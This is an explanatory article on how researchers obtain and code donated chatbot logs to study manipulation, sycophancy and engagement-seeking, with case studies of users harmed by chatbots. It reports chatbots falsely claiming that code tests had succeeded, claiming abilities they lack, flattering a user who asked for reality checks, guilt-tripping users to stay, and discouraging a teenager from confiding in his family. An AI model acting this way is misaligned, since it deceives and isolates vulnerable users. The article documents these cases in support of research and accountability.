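# Donated and user-shared chat logs as evidence of manipulative chatbot behavior

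## What are donated chat logs, and how do researchers obtain them?

A chat log is the stored record of a user's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. A transcript is one conversation from that log. The company that runs the chatbot normally holds these records, and outsiders rarely see them, so since about 2023 university researchers have asked users for their own copies. This kind of deliberate, consented transfer is called data donation, and social scientists were already using it to collect social media records. Researchers have used donated chat logs to study homework, health advice and companionship, and lately to study whether chatbots manipulate their users.

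Other evidence also bears on that last question. Companies analyze the logs they hold, or let chosen partners do so. Some users make conversations public for their own reasons, by posting them or creating a share link, and researchers collect these user-shared transcripts. Researchers also play invented users themselves, or have software do so, and record the replies. The chatbots studied fall into two loose groups. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for ongoing social or romantic conversation. Assistant chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose, though some people also treat them as companions.

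### Why the data are scarce, and why a survey is a poor substitute

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, reports that almost every researcher it consulted on AI's psychological effects had run into a shortage of data. These researchers want records of real conversations over long periods. OpenAI releases usage data under the name Signals, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Download data and methodology*, invite anyone to reuse it with attribution. But usage figures don't include what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, which someone has to read to judge whether it was manipulative.

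A few academics get more access through partnerships with AI companies. The Center for Humane Technology objects that these deals are one-off and short, that researchers need inside contacts even to ask, and that they have to trust the company to hand over everything relevant. It names no case of a company withholding unfavorable data, but companies have an incentive to do so, and outsiders have no easy way to check. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, calls for companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) asks for a simple way for users to donate their own data, which companies might find easier to grant.

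Asking people how they use chatbots is easier than collecting their logs, and it works for some questions. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the answers of 24 survey respondents with the logs of 24 donors, without linking anyone's answers to their file. The two sources roughly agreed on how much people used ChatGPT, with respondents reporting about 2.5 more sessions a week, but they differed on how people used it. Paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the logs, and one-line prompts were about 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

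With 24 people on each side, the exact gaps mean little, but the direction makes sense, since people remember long, considered requests and forget quick ones. Manipulation is probably even harder to recall, because influence that gets past a person's judgment often works by going unnoticed. A survey can record that someone felt flattered or trapped, but not the chatbot's wording, who raised a subject first, or how often the chatbot came back to it, all of which a log can show. Logs contain little about life outside the chat window, however, and Moore and colleagues had neither official diagnoses nor measured mental health outcomes for their participants.

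### Manipulation, sycophancy and engagement-seeking

Manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment instead of informing it. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that it's time for bed, and the chatbot answers that it will be alone in the dark until morning and that people who care about each other don't just leave. The reply plays on the user's guilt instead of giving a reason to stay up.

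Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a user might ask for an honest opinion of a plan to put their savings into an umbrella rental subscription business, and the chatbot might call it visionary without mentioning that, on the user's own figures, every umbrella loses money. Moore and colleagues define sycophancy more broadly, as replies that align with, affirm or elevate the user. This includes merely summarizing what the user has just written, which good listeners also do, so the study's rates of sycophancy aren't rates of harmful flattery.

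Engagement-seeking behavior is anything in a reply that serves to prolong the conversation or bring the user back. It can be harmless, as when a user asks how long to boil an egg and the chatbot gives the time, then offers to reveal a trick that most cooks don't know. The goodnight reply is also engagement-seeking, but it is manipulative. A single message can belong to all three categories.

Arguments about such messages often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One claim is that the chatbot behaved in a certain way. A genuine log establishes what the companion wrote at bedtime, though people may still disagree about what to call it.

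Another claim is that the behavior affected the user. In a log, the next message might come ten minutes later and the conversation might run until three in the morning, but the user might have stayed up anyway. Users sometimes describe effects in the log, for instance by writing that they called in sick to keep talking. This is useful, but it is the user's testimony about a cause rather than a measurement. Moore and colleagues found that certain kinds of message tend to precede longer conversations, and they present this as a correlation.

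The last claim is that the company intended the behavior. The guilt-tripping reply could come from the company's instructions to the chatbot, training that rewarded replies users liked, a character description the user wrote, or romantic fiction in the training data. Companies often deny that they optimize for time spent on their products. The log would look the same whether or not the denial was true, and checking it would require the company's internal records. A log is therefore direct evidence only for the first claim.

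### The company's own export file

Many donation projects start from a file that the company itself provides. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, ChatGPT users can request this file by choosing Export under Data controls in the settings, or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. OpenAI sends a download link within seven days, and links requested through the settings expire after 24 hours. The download is a ZIP archive containing a browser-based viewer and the conversations in JSON, a structured text format that is easier for programs to read than for people. The user then uploads the archive, or only the conversation file, to the researchers' site.

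Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, gathered about 138,000 conversations this way from 300 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and received $5 for donating. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, recruited through a similar site called Clickworker. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) also recruited through Clickworker in those four countries, and used a script on each donor's own computer to remove names and email addresses before the upload.

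Researchers on smaller projects put more effort into each donor. At Utrecht University, 15 humanities students donated through Port, a web application that runs in the donor's browser. De Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, says Port extracts the conversations from the exported archive, shows them in a searchable table, and sends nothing until the student has reviewed them and clicked to share. A research assistant stayed with the students throughout the process, which took between half an hour and an hour. Some students found it demanding, which gives a fair idea of the effort required of people who export their chats at home without help.

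Researchers can also buy exports. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a data company that pays people who opt in. The histories were de-identified before the researchers received them, meaning that details that could reveal a person's identity had been removed or replaced. This saves the researchers work, but they have to rely on someone else's de-identification.

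A full export is useful because the donor doesn't pick the conversations. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which collected account exports from 36 American undergraduates at $10 each, notes that this let the researchers read each student's whole recorded history instead of an excerpt the student chose. But an export doesn't include chats the user has deleted, so a donor can remove an embarrassing conversation first and still hand over a file that looks complete. OpenAI offers no self-service export for business, enterprise or healthcare workspaces, so conversations there are mostly unavailable to researchers.

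The file is fairly good for dating and sorting conversations. Karnam and colleagues list the text of both sides, the creation time and the model used, among other fields. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, an outside guide to the format, marks the model label as optional for each message. Karnam and colleagues don't list the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation and that users don't normally see.

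Donated logs only partly capture memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) traced it through the "bio" tool, which ChatGPT uses to store, change or delete memories, and found uses of the tool in 1,058 conversations from 65 of 80 donors. These records show what the chatbot saved and when, but not everything the model was given when it wrote a particular reply.

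### The legal right behind the export

For people in the European Union, the export has a legal basis in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives a person the right to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Article 20, the right to portability, lets them get a machine-readable copy of data they have "provided" to the company and pass it on to somebody else. Article 15 is probably more useful for this research, because a chatbot's replies may not count as data the user provided. Neither article clearly covers a system prompt that is identical for every user, because it isn't about anyone in particular.

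Karnam and colleagues describe their whole dataset as a GDPR donation, but 149 of the 300 donors lived in the United States, where people ordinarily can't invoke the regulation. Those donors could still get their chat logs because OpenAI offers an export to all users. Formal requests can go badly. In its *Digital Omnibus reality check*, the privacy group noyb reports that companies failed to answer 83.5% of access requests properly.

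The right of access may become narrower. René Mahieu calls it "motive-blind" in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a company must provide access whatever the person's reason for asking. The court limited this in March 2026, ruling that a company may refuse a request whose sole purpose is to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. Donating a chat log to a university is a very different purpose.

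The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would let companies treat a request as excessive when a person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Mahieu finds the wording ambiguous. It could restate the existing rule against abusive requests, or it could make any other purpose an abuse, which would let a company refuse someone who wanted their log for a study. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission would follow, so the existing right stands for now.

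### Extensions, surveys and support groups

A browser extension copies conversations from the chatbot's website while the user is logged in. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a Google Chrome extension, written by the researchers, that did all its processing on the participant's own device and saved their Character.AI conversations as a JSON file. At the end of a survey, 237 participants uploaded their files. The *Chatbot Data Donation Tool* on the Chrome Web Store, whose developer gives a Stanford email address, is a similar extension. Its listing showed a last update on 9 November 2025 and 16 users. Donors have no reason to keep the extension afterwards, so the number of people who donated may be higher. These extensions can copy only what the site makes available to a logged-in user, which would normally leave out the system prompt and often the model version.

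Researchers looking for people a chatbot may have harmed have mostly asked them to send whatever they can. SPIRALS (Stanford Psychological Impact, Risk, And LLM Safety) asks visitors to its recruitment page whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot, and invites them to describe it and, if they wish, add transcripts. The page presents a paper by Moore and colleagues, who ran their survey from September 2025 to January 2026. The page still had its "Participate" button on 28 May 2026, which suggests that the project kept collecting after the paper appeared.

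Every question in that survey, including the upload, was optional, and only four of the 19 participants gave demographic details. The researchers couldn't establish which model nine of the participants had talked to. They excluded logs that were hard to parse, including image files, and note that logs often cover only part of a user's history with a chatbot.

Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that runs a community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With each person's consent, the researchers received the logs with identifiers already removed and without demographic details. An intermediary like this can reach people who would never answer a stranger's survey about what happened to them, but the researchers learn less about who those people are.

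The University of Sydney's Everyday GenAI project is recruiting up to 50 adults in Australia who aren't in formal education and have used a generative AI tool at least weekly for six months, whether or not they have experienced harm. The project's *Participant Information Statement* (2026) describes two online interviews, about two weeks apart, in which participants share their screens while using the tools. The researcher also shows them how to request their log, check it and send it securely. The team waits at least four weeks after receiving a log before analysing it, so that participants can change their minds. Those who complete both interviews receive a gift card worth 50 Australian dollars. The recruitment page was still open to volunteers on 13 August 2026, and the team plans to switch off the sign-up link when the places fill.

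A ChatGPT export includes a profile file with details such as the user's name, email address and phone number, so the information participants in Sydney read, that most tools anonymize the log by default, is too optimistic for ChatGPT. Karnam and colleagues deliberately did not collect that file. The interviews are valuable because researchers can ask about the purpose of a puzzling conversation, which log files don't record.

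The two invitations will attract different people, which limits what researchers can learn from either. Researchers can't estimate how common harm is from a page that asks for harmful experiences, and a group of fifty regular users may not include a severe case. Selection bias is error that arises because the people or conversations in a study differ systematically from those outside it, and each way of obtaining logs introduces its own form of this bias.

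### Conversations that reach researchers without an export

Many people have screenshots of their chats readily available. Screenshots take seconds to make and can preserve a conversation that the user later deletes. But they cut off whatever came before and after, show a date or model name only if it was on the screen, and must be converted to text before a program can search them.

Researchers can also give people free access to a chatbot in exchange for the right to keep the conversations. The public dataset WildChat came from such a service, which ran on OpenAI's models but wasn't ChatGPT itself. The operator of such a service can log the time and model of every exchange and knows what instructions it gave the model. Karnam and colleagues object that users knew from the start that others would see their conversations and may have behaved differently as a result. WildChat also contains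 few long relationships with the chatbot, since nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation.

Public share links provide single conversations that users thought worth showing. ShareGPT, an early collection, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a Chrome extension. Such a collection omits the rest of each user's history, so researchers can't tell whether a shared conversation was typical. According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, a full ChatGPT export includes a file listing the conversations the user has shared by link. Researchers with donated exports could therefore compare shared conversations with unshared ones.

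Court filings are the rarest source. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had used ChatGPT for months, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family's lawsuit made portions of his conversations public. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports from the filings that the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did. That count requires the full log, but the public can read only the parts quoted in the filings, and lawyers select those parts to win a case. One advantage of litigation over donation is that a court can order a company to produce internal documents, which are the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about intent.

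The table lists the context that each route tends to lose. It is approximate because companies change their formats without notice and an uploaded file contains only what its owner had.

| Route | System prompt | Memory | Persona settings | Deleted chats | Timestamps | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT export | Lost | Traces of saved entries | Uncertain | Lost | Kept | Usually kept |
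| Browser extension | Lost | Usually lost | Usually lost | Lost | Depends on the tool | Often lost |
| Survey upload | Usually lost | Depends on the file | Usually lost | Usually lost | Depends on the file | Often lost |
| Support group | Usually lost | Depends on the file | Usually lost | Usually lost | Depends on the file | Often lost |
| Screenshots | Lost | Lost | Usually lost | Kept if captured in time | Only if on screen | Only if on screen |
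| Free chat service | Known to the operator | No record from the user's usual chatbot | Only if typed into the chat | Depends on the operator | Kept | Kept |
| Share link | Usually lost | Usually lost | Usually lost | Usually lost | Varies by platform | Varies by platform |
| Court filing | Only if disclosed | Only if disclosed | Only if disclosed | Only if recovered | Often quoted | Sometimes stated |

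For companion chatbots, the most serious omission from donated logs may be the persona settings. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reanalyzed donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, keeping 145 of 553 after excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. The transcripts lacked the settings that users or platforms had created, so the Character.AI results are averages over many different characters.

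If one of those characters tells a user not to go out tonight because it gets jealous, the chatbot may be following a description in which the user made it a jealous lover, or the jealousy may come from the product itself. The transcript would look the same either way. Partly to make up for this, the study added 386 transcripts from an experiment in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This chatbot had memory and a minimal system prompt, and the researchers knew what instructions it had.

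## How do researchers decide that a message is manipulative?

Researchers use codes to classify messages consistently across hundreds of thousands of them. A code is a defined label, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient", that a reader can apply to a message, and a codebook is the full set of codes. None of the log studies discussed below has a code for manipulation itself. Their codes cover narrower behaviors, and calling any of these manipulative requires a further judgment.

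### Writing the codebook

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, built their codebook mainly by reading chat logs. Five of them started with samples and the three complete logs they had at the time, noted recurring themes, and drew on psychiatric rating scales and diagnostic criteria for psychosis. They cut an initial 53 codes to 28, weighing how worrying each behavior was against how often it appeared.

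Each code has a description, exclusions and worked examples. The code for claiming a unique connection requires a comparison with other people, so "I'm the only one who gets you" counts but "You're my everything" doesn't. The team coded sample messages by hand, had a language model code the same ones, and rewrote the codes where the two disagreed. Three rounds of this presumably made the definitions clearer, but the process also favors distinctions that a language model can draw.

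Other researchers start from published work. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, drew 14 signs of emotional overreliance on a chatbot from 44 papers, and 35 kinds of relational harm from another 69. Thirteen of the harms never appeared in the Replika and Character.AI logs they studied. A codebook built from logs, by contrast, has no code for a tactic that those logs didn't contain. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, two authors combined the approaches by revising existing categories over ten rounds of 100 turns each.

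### Handing the reading to a language model

Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages, far too many to code by hand, so they used an LLM annotator, a language model instructed to apply codes in place of a human reader. For each code, the model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) received the definition, the message and the three messages before it. It returned a short rationale, supporting quotes and a score from 0 to 10.

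A cutoff then turned the score into a yes or no. The cutoff was 7 for most codes, but 9 for those about self-harm and violence and a few others. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more messages.

A cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reused 16 of the codes to test newer chatbots. It kept the cutoffs but replaced Gemini with GPT-5.1 as the annotator, and a 7 from GPT-5.1 may not be equivalent to a 7 from Gemini. Changing the annotator can matter a good deal. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, switching from Gemini to Claude changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the amount of earlier conversation the annotator saw. The two models agreed on 75.6% of the labels for chatbot replies, but the study's main results were similar with both.

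### Measuring agreement

The usual check is to have people code a sample and compare. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two readers who almost always answer no will almost always agree, even if they never pick out the same message. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of messages on which the two readers agree. C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

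Suppose a researcher and an LLM annotator each flag 10 messages out of 100, 4 of them the same. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so observed agreement (A) is 0.88. By chance, both would flag a message 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would flag it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement (C) is 0.82. Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C) = 0.06 / 0.18, or about .33, which is weak despite the 88% agreement.

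Moore and colleagues checked the annotator's work on 560 messages. For each code, they used ten messages the annotator had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three people coded each message without seeing the annotator's answer. The annotator matched the human majority on 77.9% of messages, compared with about 49% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of .566. The humans' agreement with one another was .613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

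The gap between those two figures is larger than it looks, because a majority vote smooths out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single reader. All the human coders had also co-written the study and knew the codebook well, so outsiders would probably agree less.

The averages also cover very different codes. The table lists some of them, with the number of flagged messages in the sample that the human majority confirmed.

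| Code applied to the chatbot's message | Flags confirmed | Kappa, LLM and human majority | Kappa, human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | 13 of 14 | .886 | .792 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | .898 | .600 |
| Claims a unique connection | 7 of 11 | .612 | .560 |
| Summarizes what the user said | 3 of 9 | .355 | .739 |
| Encourages or enables violence | 3 of 10 | .300 | .880 |
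| Misrepresents its abilities | 5 of 14 | .250 | .384 |
| Attributes grand significance | 4 of 13 | .237 | .167 |
| Expresses platonic affinity | 1 of 6 | .028 | .111 |

With 20 messages per code, a couple of changed votes would move any of these figures a lot. Still, the annotator seems good at recognizing declarations of love and claims to have feelings. It seems bad at judging whether praise amounts to "grand significance", which people couldn't agree on either.

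Moore and colleagues report conflicting agreement figures for misrepresented abilities. Their discussion of limitations gives .08 for the LLM and .45 for humans, while their appendix gives .250 and .384. The counts in the appendix work out to .250 for the LLM, but even that is poor for a code that the LLM annotator applied to 83,342 messages. For "dismisses counterevidence", neither the LLM annotator nor the human majority found any cases in the sample, so the sample provides almost no evidence about whether the 6,145 messages flagged elsewhere were flagged correctly.

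Two researchers also read every message flagged for a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones, and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. This removes false alarms but can't recover messages the annotator missed, perhaps because the user wrote in euphemisms. They don't report a full review of replies flagged as encouraging self-harm or violence. People confirmed 3 of 10 flagged messages in each sample of those replies.

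### Errors that push in one direction

Moore and colleagues' random messages are the better guide to how the annotator behaves across a whole log. The annotator flagged 49 of these 280 messages, nearly twice the 25 that the human majority flagged. The kappa for this half of the sample, .448, doesn't show whether the annotator flags too many messages or too few. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, warns that agreement scores can hide this kind of systematic over- or under-counting. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that both systematic errors and errors that scatter in both directions can distort results even when agreement is high.

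*When Chatbots Accommodate* reported respectable overall agreement on 300 exchanges. The annotator's kappa was .70 with one author and .59 with the other, and the authors' kappa with each other was .66. But the annotator found only 29% to 34% of the replies that the authors had coded as pushback, boundary-setting or referral to outside help. When it applied that label, it was right 85% to 92% of the time.

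It also missed more than half of the replies that endorsed a user's belief, often labeling them as emotional validation. These misses make a chatbot look less compliant than it is, while missed pushback makes it look more compliant, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Why rare behavior is hard to count

Suppose an annotator catches 90% of the messages that qualify for a code (its sensitivity) and passes over 99% of those that don't (its specificity). If 100 messages in a log of 100,000 qualify, the annotator catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are right, so its precision is about 8%, and the log appears to contain about eleven times as much of the behavior as it does.

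If 1 message in 5 is manipulative, the same annotator catches 18,000 of the 20,000 real cases and wrongly flags 800 other messages, for a precision of about 96%.

In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, three to five people coded each transcript. Their median agreement was .76 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows the number of coders to vary. The researchers then tested whether language models could reproduce the human labels for the 14 signs of overreliance. At least one combination of model and prompt did so satisfactorily for 12 of the signs, but none found any cases of the two rarest, one of which occurred five times and the other once.

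One in five messages in the test sets was positive. In the logs, users described the chatbot as uniquely able to meet their needs 16 times in 12,726 turns, or about once in 800. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures won't carry over to rates this low.

Rare behavior can sometimes be labeled with few false alarms. The suicidal-thoughts code produced only 12 across a collection that must include well over 100,000 user messages, so its specificity was far above 99%. People who write that they want to die often use distinctive words, and the definition required an explicit statement. A chatbot message that plays on someone's guilt can be phrased in many more ways.

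If researchers know the error rates, they can correct the total. The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate, then divides by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In the rare example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), which recovers the true rate of 0.001. With a false-alarm rate of 1.05% instead of 1%, the same calculation gives less than half that.

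*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends having people check many messages that don't qualify, because the false-alarm rate is the main source of uncertainty for rare categories. Ten random messages per code are far too few, because even if the automated annotator got all ten right, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

A related approach combines a small human-coded sample with a model's labels for everything else. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that human labels alone give an unbiased but noisy estimate, and that simply adding the model's labels reduces the noise but can introduce the model's bias. Statistical estimators that use the human labels to correct the model's can reduce the noise with less of this bias. They correct only totals, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular message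 was manipulative still has to read it.

### Role-play and sincere belief

When a chatbot tells a user that the stars have chosen them, the message is dialogue if they are playing a fantasy game, but the same words may feed a delusion if the user has come to believe them.

Moore and colleagues count a message as delusional only if it appears to express genuine belief, not fiction, metaphor or a joke, and they exclude widely held beliefs such as astrology and common religions. Their codes for violence exclude role-play, those for romantic interest include it, and the one for claims of sentience doesn't mention it. A love scene that the user requested can therefore be coded as a chatbot claiming to have feelings.

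The annotator also receives only three earlier messages. If the user set up a story forty messages earlier, those three may not show that it is a story. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the annotator distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but still found misreadings. In one borderline case, the annotator and one of three human coders classified a passage that mentioned blowing up fake worlds for fun as encouragement to violence.

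Studies of companion chatbots often remove role-play before coding. Nguyen and colleagues read 155 transcripts and excluded 41 that consisted only of storytelling, but some of the remaining conversations were ambiguous. In one, a user asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy." The researchers coded the user as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, though the user may have been playing.

Removing fictional conversations can also remove the start of a real problem. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes conversations that seemed to begin as role-play and gradually became sincere delusional belief. One of Moore and colleagues' participants started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

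A model may treat a conversation as fiction when the user does not. In *DelusionEval*, the reasoning text of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model ruled out claiming sentience "in a scientific sense" but treated claiming to be alive as acceptable "within the narrative". A user who no longer realizes that the conversation is fiction would still be misled. A judgment about manipulation therefore depends on whether the user understands that it is a story. The best evidence is in the user's own messages, such as a remark made outside the story or a real-life decision that depends on it, but these can be hundreds of messages away from the one being judged.

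### Repetition and heavy users

"I'm always here for you" is a kind message after a bad day, but it is part of a harmful pattern if a companion chatbot sends it every night and keeps giving the user reasons not to call a friend. Nguyen and colleagues argue more generally that one supportive reply may be appropriate, while repeated replies that encourage withdrawal from other people may deepen overreliance.

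When researchers code each message separately, they give the first reassurance and the hundredth the same code. To find a pattern of repeated reassurance, they have to look at how the codes accumulate across a user's history, which requires a long, dated log. Nguyen and colleagues included a code for compulsively returning to the chatbot, but the evidence for this lies mostly between conversations rather than within them. The code was applied once, and the coders agreed on it less than on any other code for which agreement could be calculated.

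Long histories also skew results when researchers pool messages from different users. One participant's log accounts for 121,415 of Moore and colleagues' 391,562 messages, or 31%, while the smallest log has 125. The annotator flagged 45,086 chatbot messages for romantic interest, which is roughly 23% of chatbot messages if chatbots wrote about half of the total. The average of the participants' individual rates is only 9.1%, because a few very long romances contain most of the flagged messages.

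Moore and colleagues mostly report the average across participants, even where the wording suggests a share of all messages. Averaging this way stops one person from dominating the result, but it gives a log of 125 messages the same weight as one of 121,415. Readers need to know which figure is reported, because the average describes a typical participant, while a share of all messages describes the whole collection.

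Other collections are just as uneven. Five transcripts contain 60.7% of the turns that Nguyen and colleagues coded for overreliance. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the Replika conversations average 564 turns, but half have 30 or fewer.

### Which codes measure manipulation?

Ten of Moore and colleagues' 28 codes describe the user, for instance as isolated or in love with the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues' signs of overreliance also describe the user. Both may show who is vulnerable to manipulation, but not that a chatbot manipulated anyone.

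A few of the chatbot codes come close to describing influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. Explaining away counterevidence removes a check on a false belief. Claiming to understand the user better than anyone else can discourage them from asking someone who might disagree. False claims about the chatbot's abilities and unearned claims that an idea is historically important give the user a bad basis for decisions. Judging even these messages requires context, since an idea may really be important. The human coders' low agreement on grand significance suggests that this context is hard to judge from four messages.

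Other codes mark behavior that often accompanies manipulation but is also ordinary when there is none. *When Chatbots Accommodate* traces its category of emotional validation to earlier studies of emotional support, where reflecting feelings, paraphrasing and reassurance are standard techniques. Two of Moore and colleagues' six sycophancy codes, for summaries and encouragement, cover the same techniques. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes also fit conversations without delusions, and they advise against using the codebook to decide which logs are delusional.

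A reply can be dangerous without being manipulative. For example, a chatbot might give accurate instructions for hurting someone without manipulating the person who asked.

Some codes also overlap by definition. "I love you" from a chatbot counts as both romantic interest and a claim to have feelings, so these two codes will appear together more often than chance would predict, regardless of how the chatbot affects the user.

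The codebook has no code for pressure to stay in a conversation. Coders would probably mark a companion chatbot's guilt-tripping reply to "goodnight" as claiming feelings, and perhaps as expressing affection. The coded data would not distinguish that reply from one in which the chatbot said it had enjoyed the evening and wished the user good night.

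## What do logs from people who report harm show?

The first logs of this kind became public one at a time, through journalists and courts. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. After he stopped believing this, he commented about it on Reddit, which led The New York Times to contact him. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* is DT Next's syndicated copy of the resulting Times story.

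Brooks gave the newspaper a full export of his conversations, but it published only excerpts. The reporters focused on the chats from 6 May, when Brooks asked about the number pi, and with his permission sent parts of them to outside experts and to OpenAI. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. The reporters read hundreds of pages and used AI systems to search and summarize the log. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later studied the whole exchange, according to Fortune (2025).

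Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Eight hours into the conversation, when he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy." At first it wrote real programs to test whether his formula could break encryption, but when these made little progress, it falsely reported success. It claimed it could keep working while he slept, which it couldn't do. When the experts he wrote to didn't reply, it told him they were silent because his findings were so serious.

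This comes close to manipulation in the sense used here. Brooks hadn't finished high school and couldn't check the mathematics, so he relied on the chatbot to check it, and it gave him false results. His doubts were reasonable, but he had no true information to test them against.

The log doesn't show that anything in the system aimed at this effect. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, described chatbots as "improv machines" that keep adding to the story. The mathematician Terence Tao told the reporters that language models often cheat when someone asks them for code to verify a claim. Either tendency could have produced the same messages.

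Clinicians disagreed about what had happened to Brooks, even with a log this long. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

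Adler ran the Brooks log through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same classifiers' results for ordinary conversations.

After Adam Raine died, his family searched for his conversations, and their lawsuit quotes parts of them. The Center for Humane Technology says the filings show that he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and that it became a confidant over the following months. PolitiFact reports that, according to court documents, Texas college student Zane Shamblin also first used ChatGPT for help with homework.

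According to the Center, the filings also describe ChatGPT discouraging Raine from talking to his family. This is stronger evidence of manipulation than how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide, because a reply urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. Discouraging a teenager from confiding in his family cuts him off from people who might see his situation differently. But the public can't read the surrounding messages.

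Publicity about one case can reveal others. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who was still convinced he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the Times story about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he realized the same thing had happened to him. Brooks joined a support group, and Moore and colleagues thank him for helping connect them with study participants.

### The nineteen logs

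The Human Line Project, a Quebec-based group, referred 12 of the study's 19 participants, according to its founder, Etienne Brisson. Patriquin (2026), in *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*, reports that Brisson founded the group in March 2025 and that it had helped 357 people a year later. The researchers advertised their survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events in their logs, so those events have outside confirmation.

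The 391,562 messages come from 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. The dated logs cover between 346 and 1,006 days. Five people supplied only one conversation each, so the researchers couldn't see how the chatbot behaved toward them at other times.

Of the chats for which Moore and colleagues could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a reputation for flattery, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. The researchers found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats too, but had too little data to compare the two models.

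The researchers excluded logs that they couldn't easily parse, that weren't in English, or that showed no evidence of delusions. All 19 logs in the study therefore contain delusions. A log from someone whose companion chatbot had pressured them into spending money, for instance, would have been excluded unless it also showed signs of delusion.

Nine of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and nine involve the idea that the AI is sentient. In six, the user developed rituals, such as a special greeting meant to prove that the chatbot was still the same being. The researchers noticed two loose groups. Some people made fantastical discoveries with a chatbot they regarded as a partner, while others fell in love with theirs. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

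### How often the chatbots flattered users or claimed to be sentient

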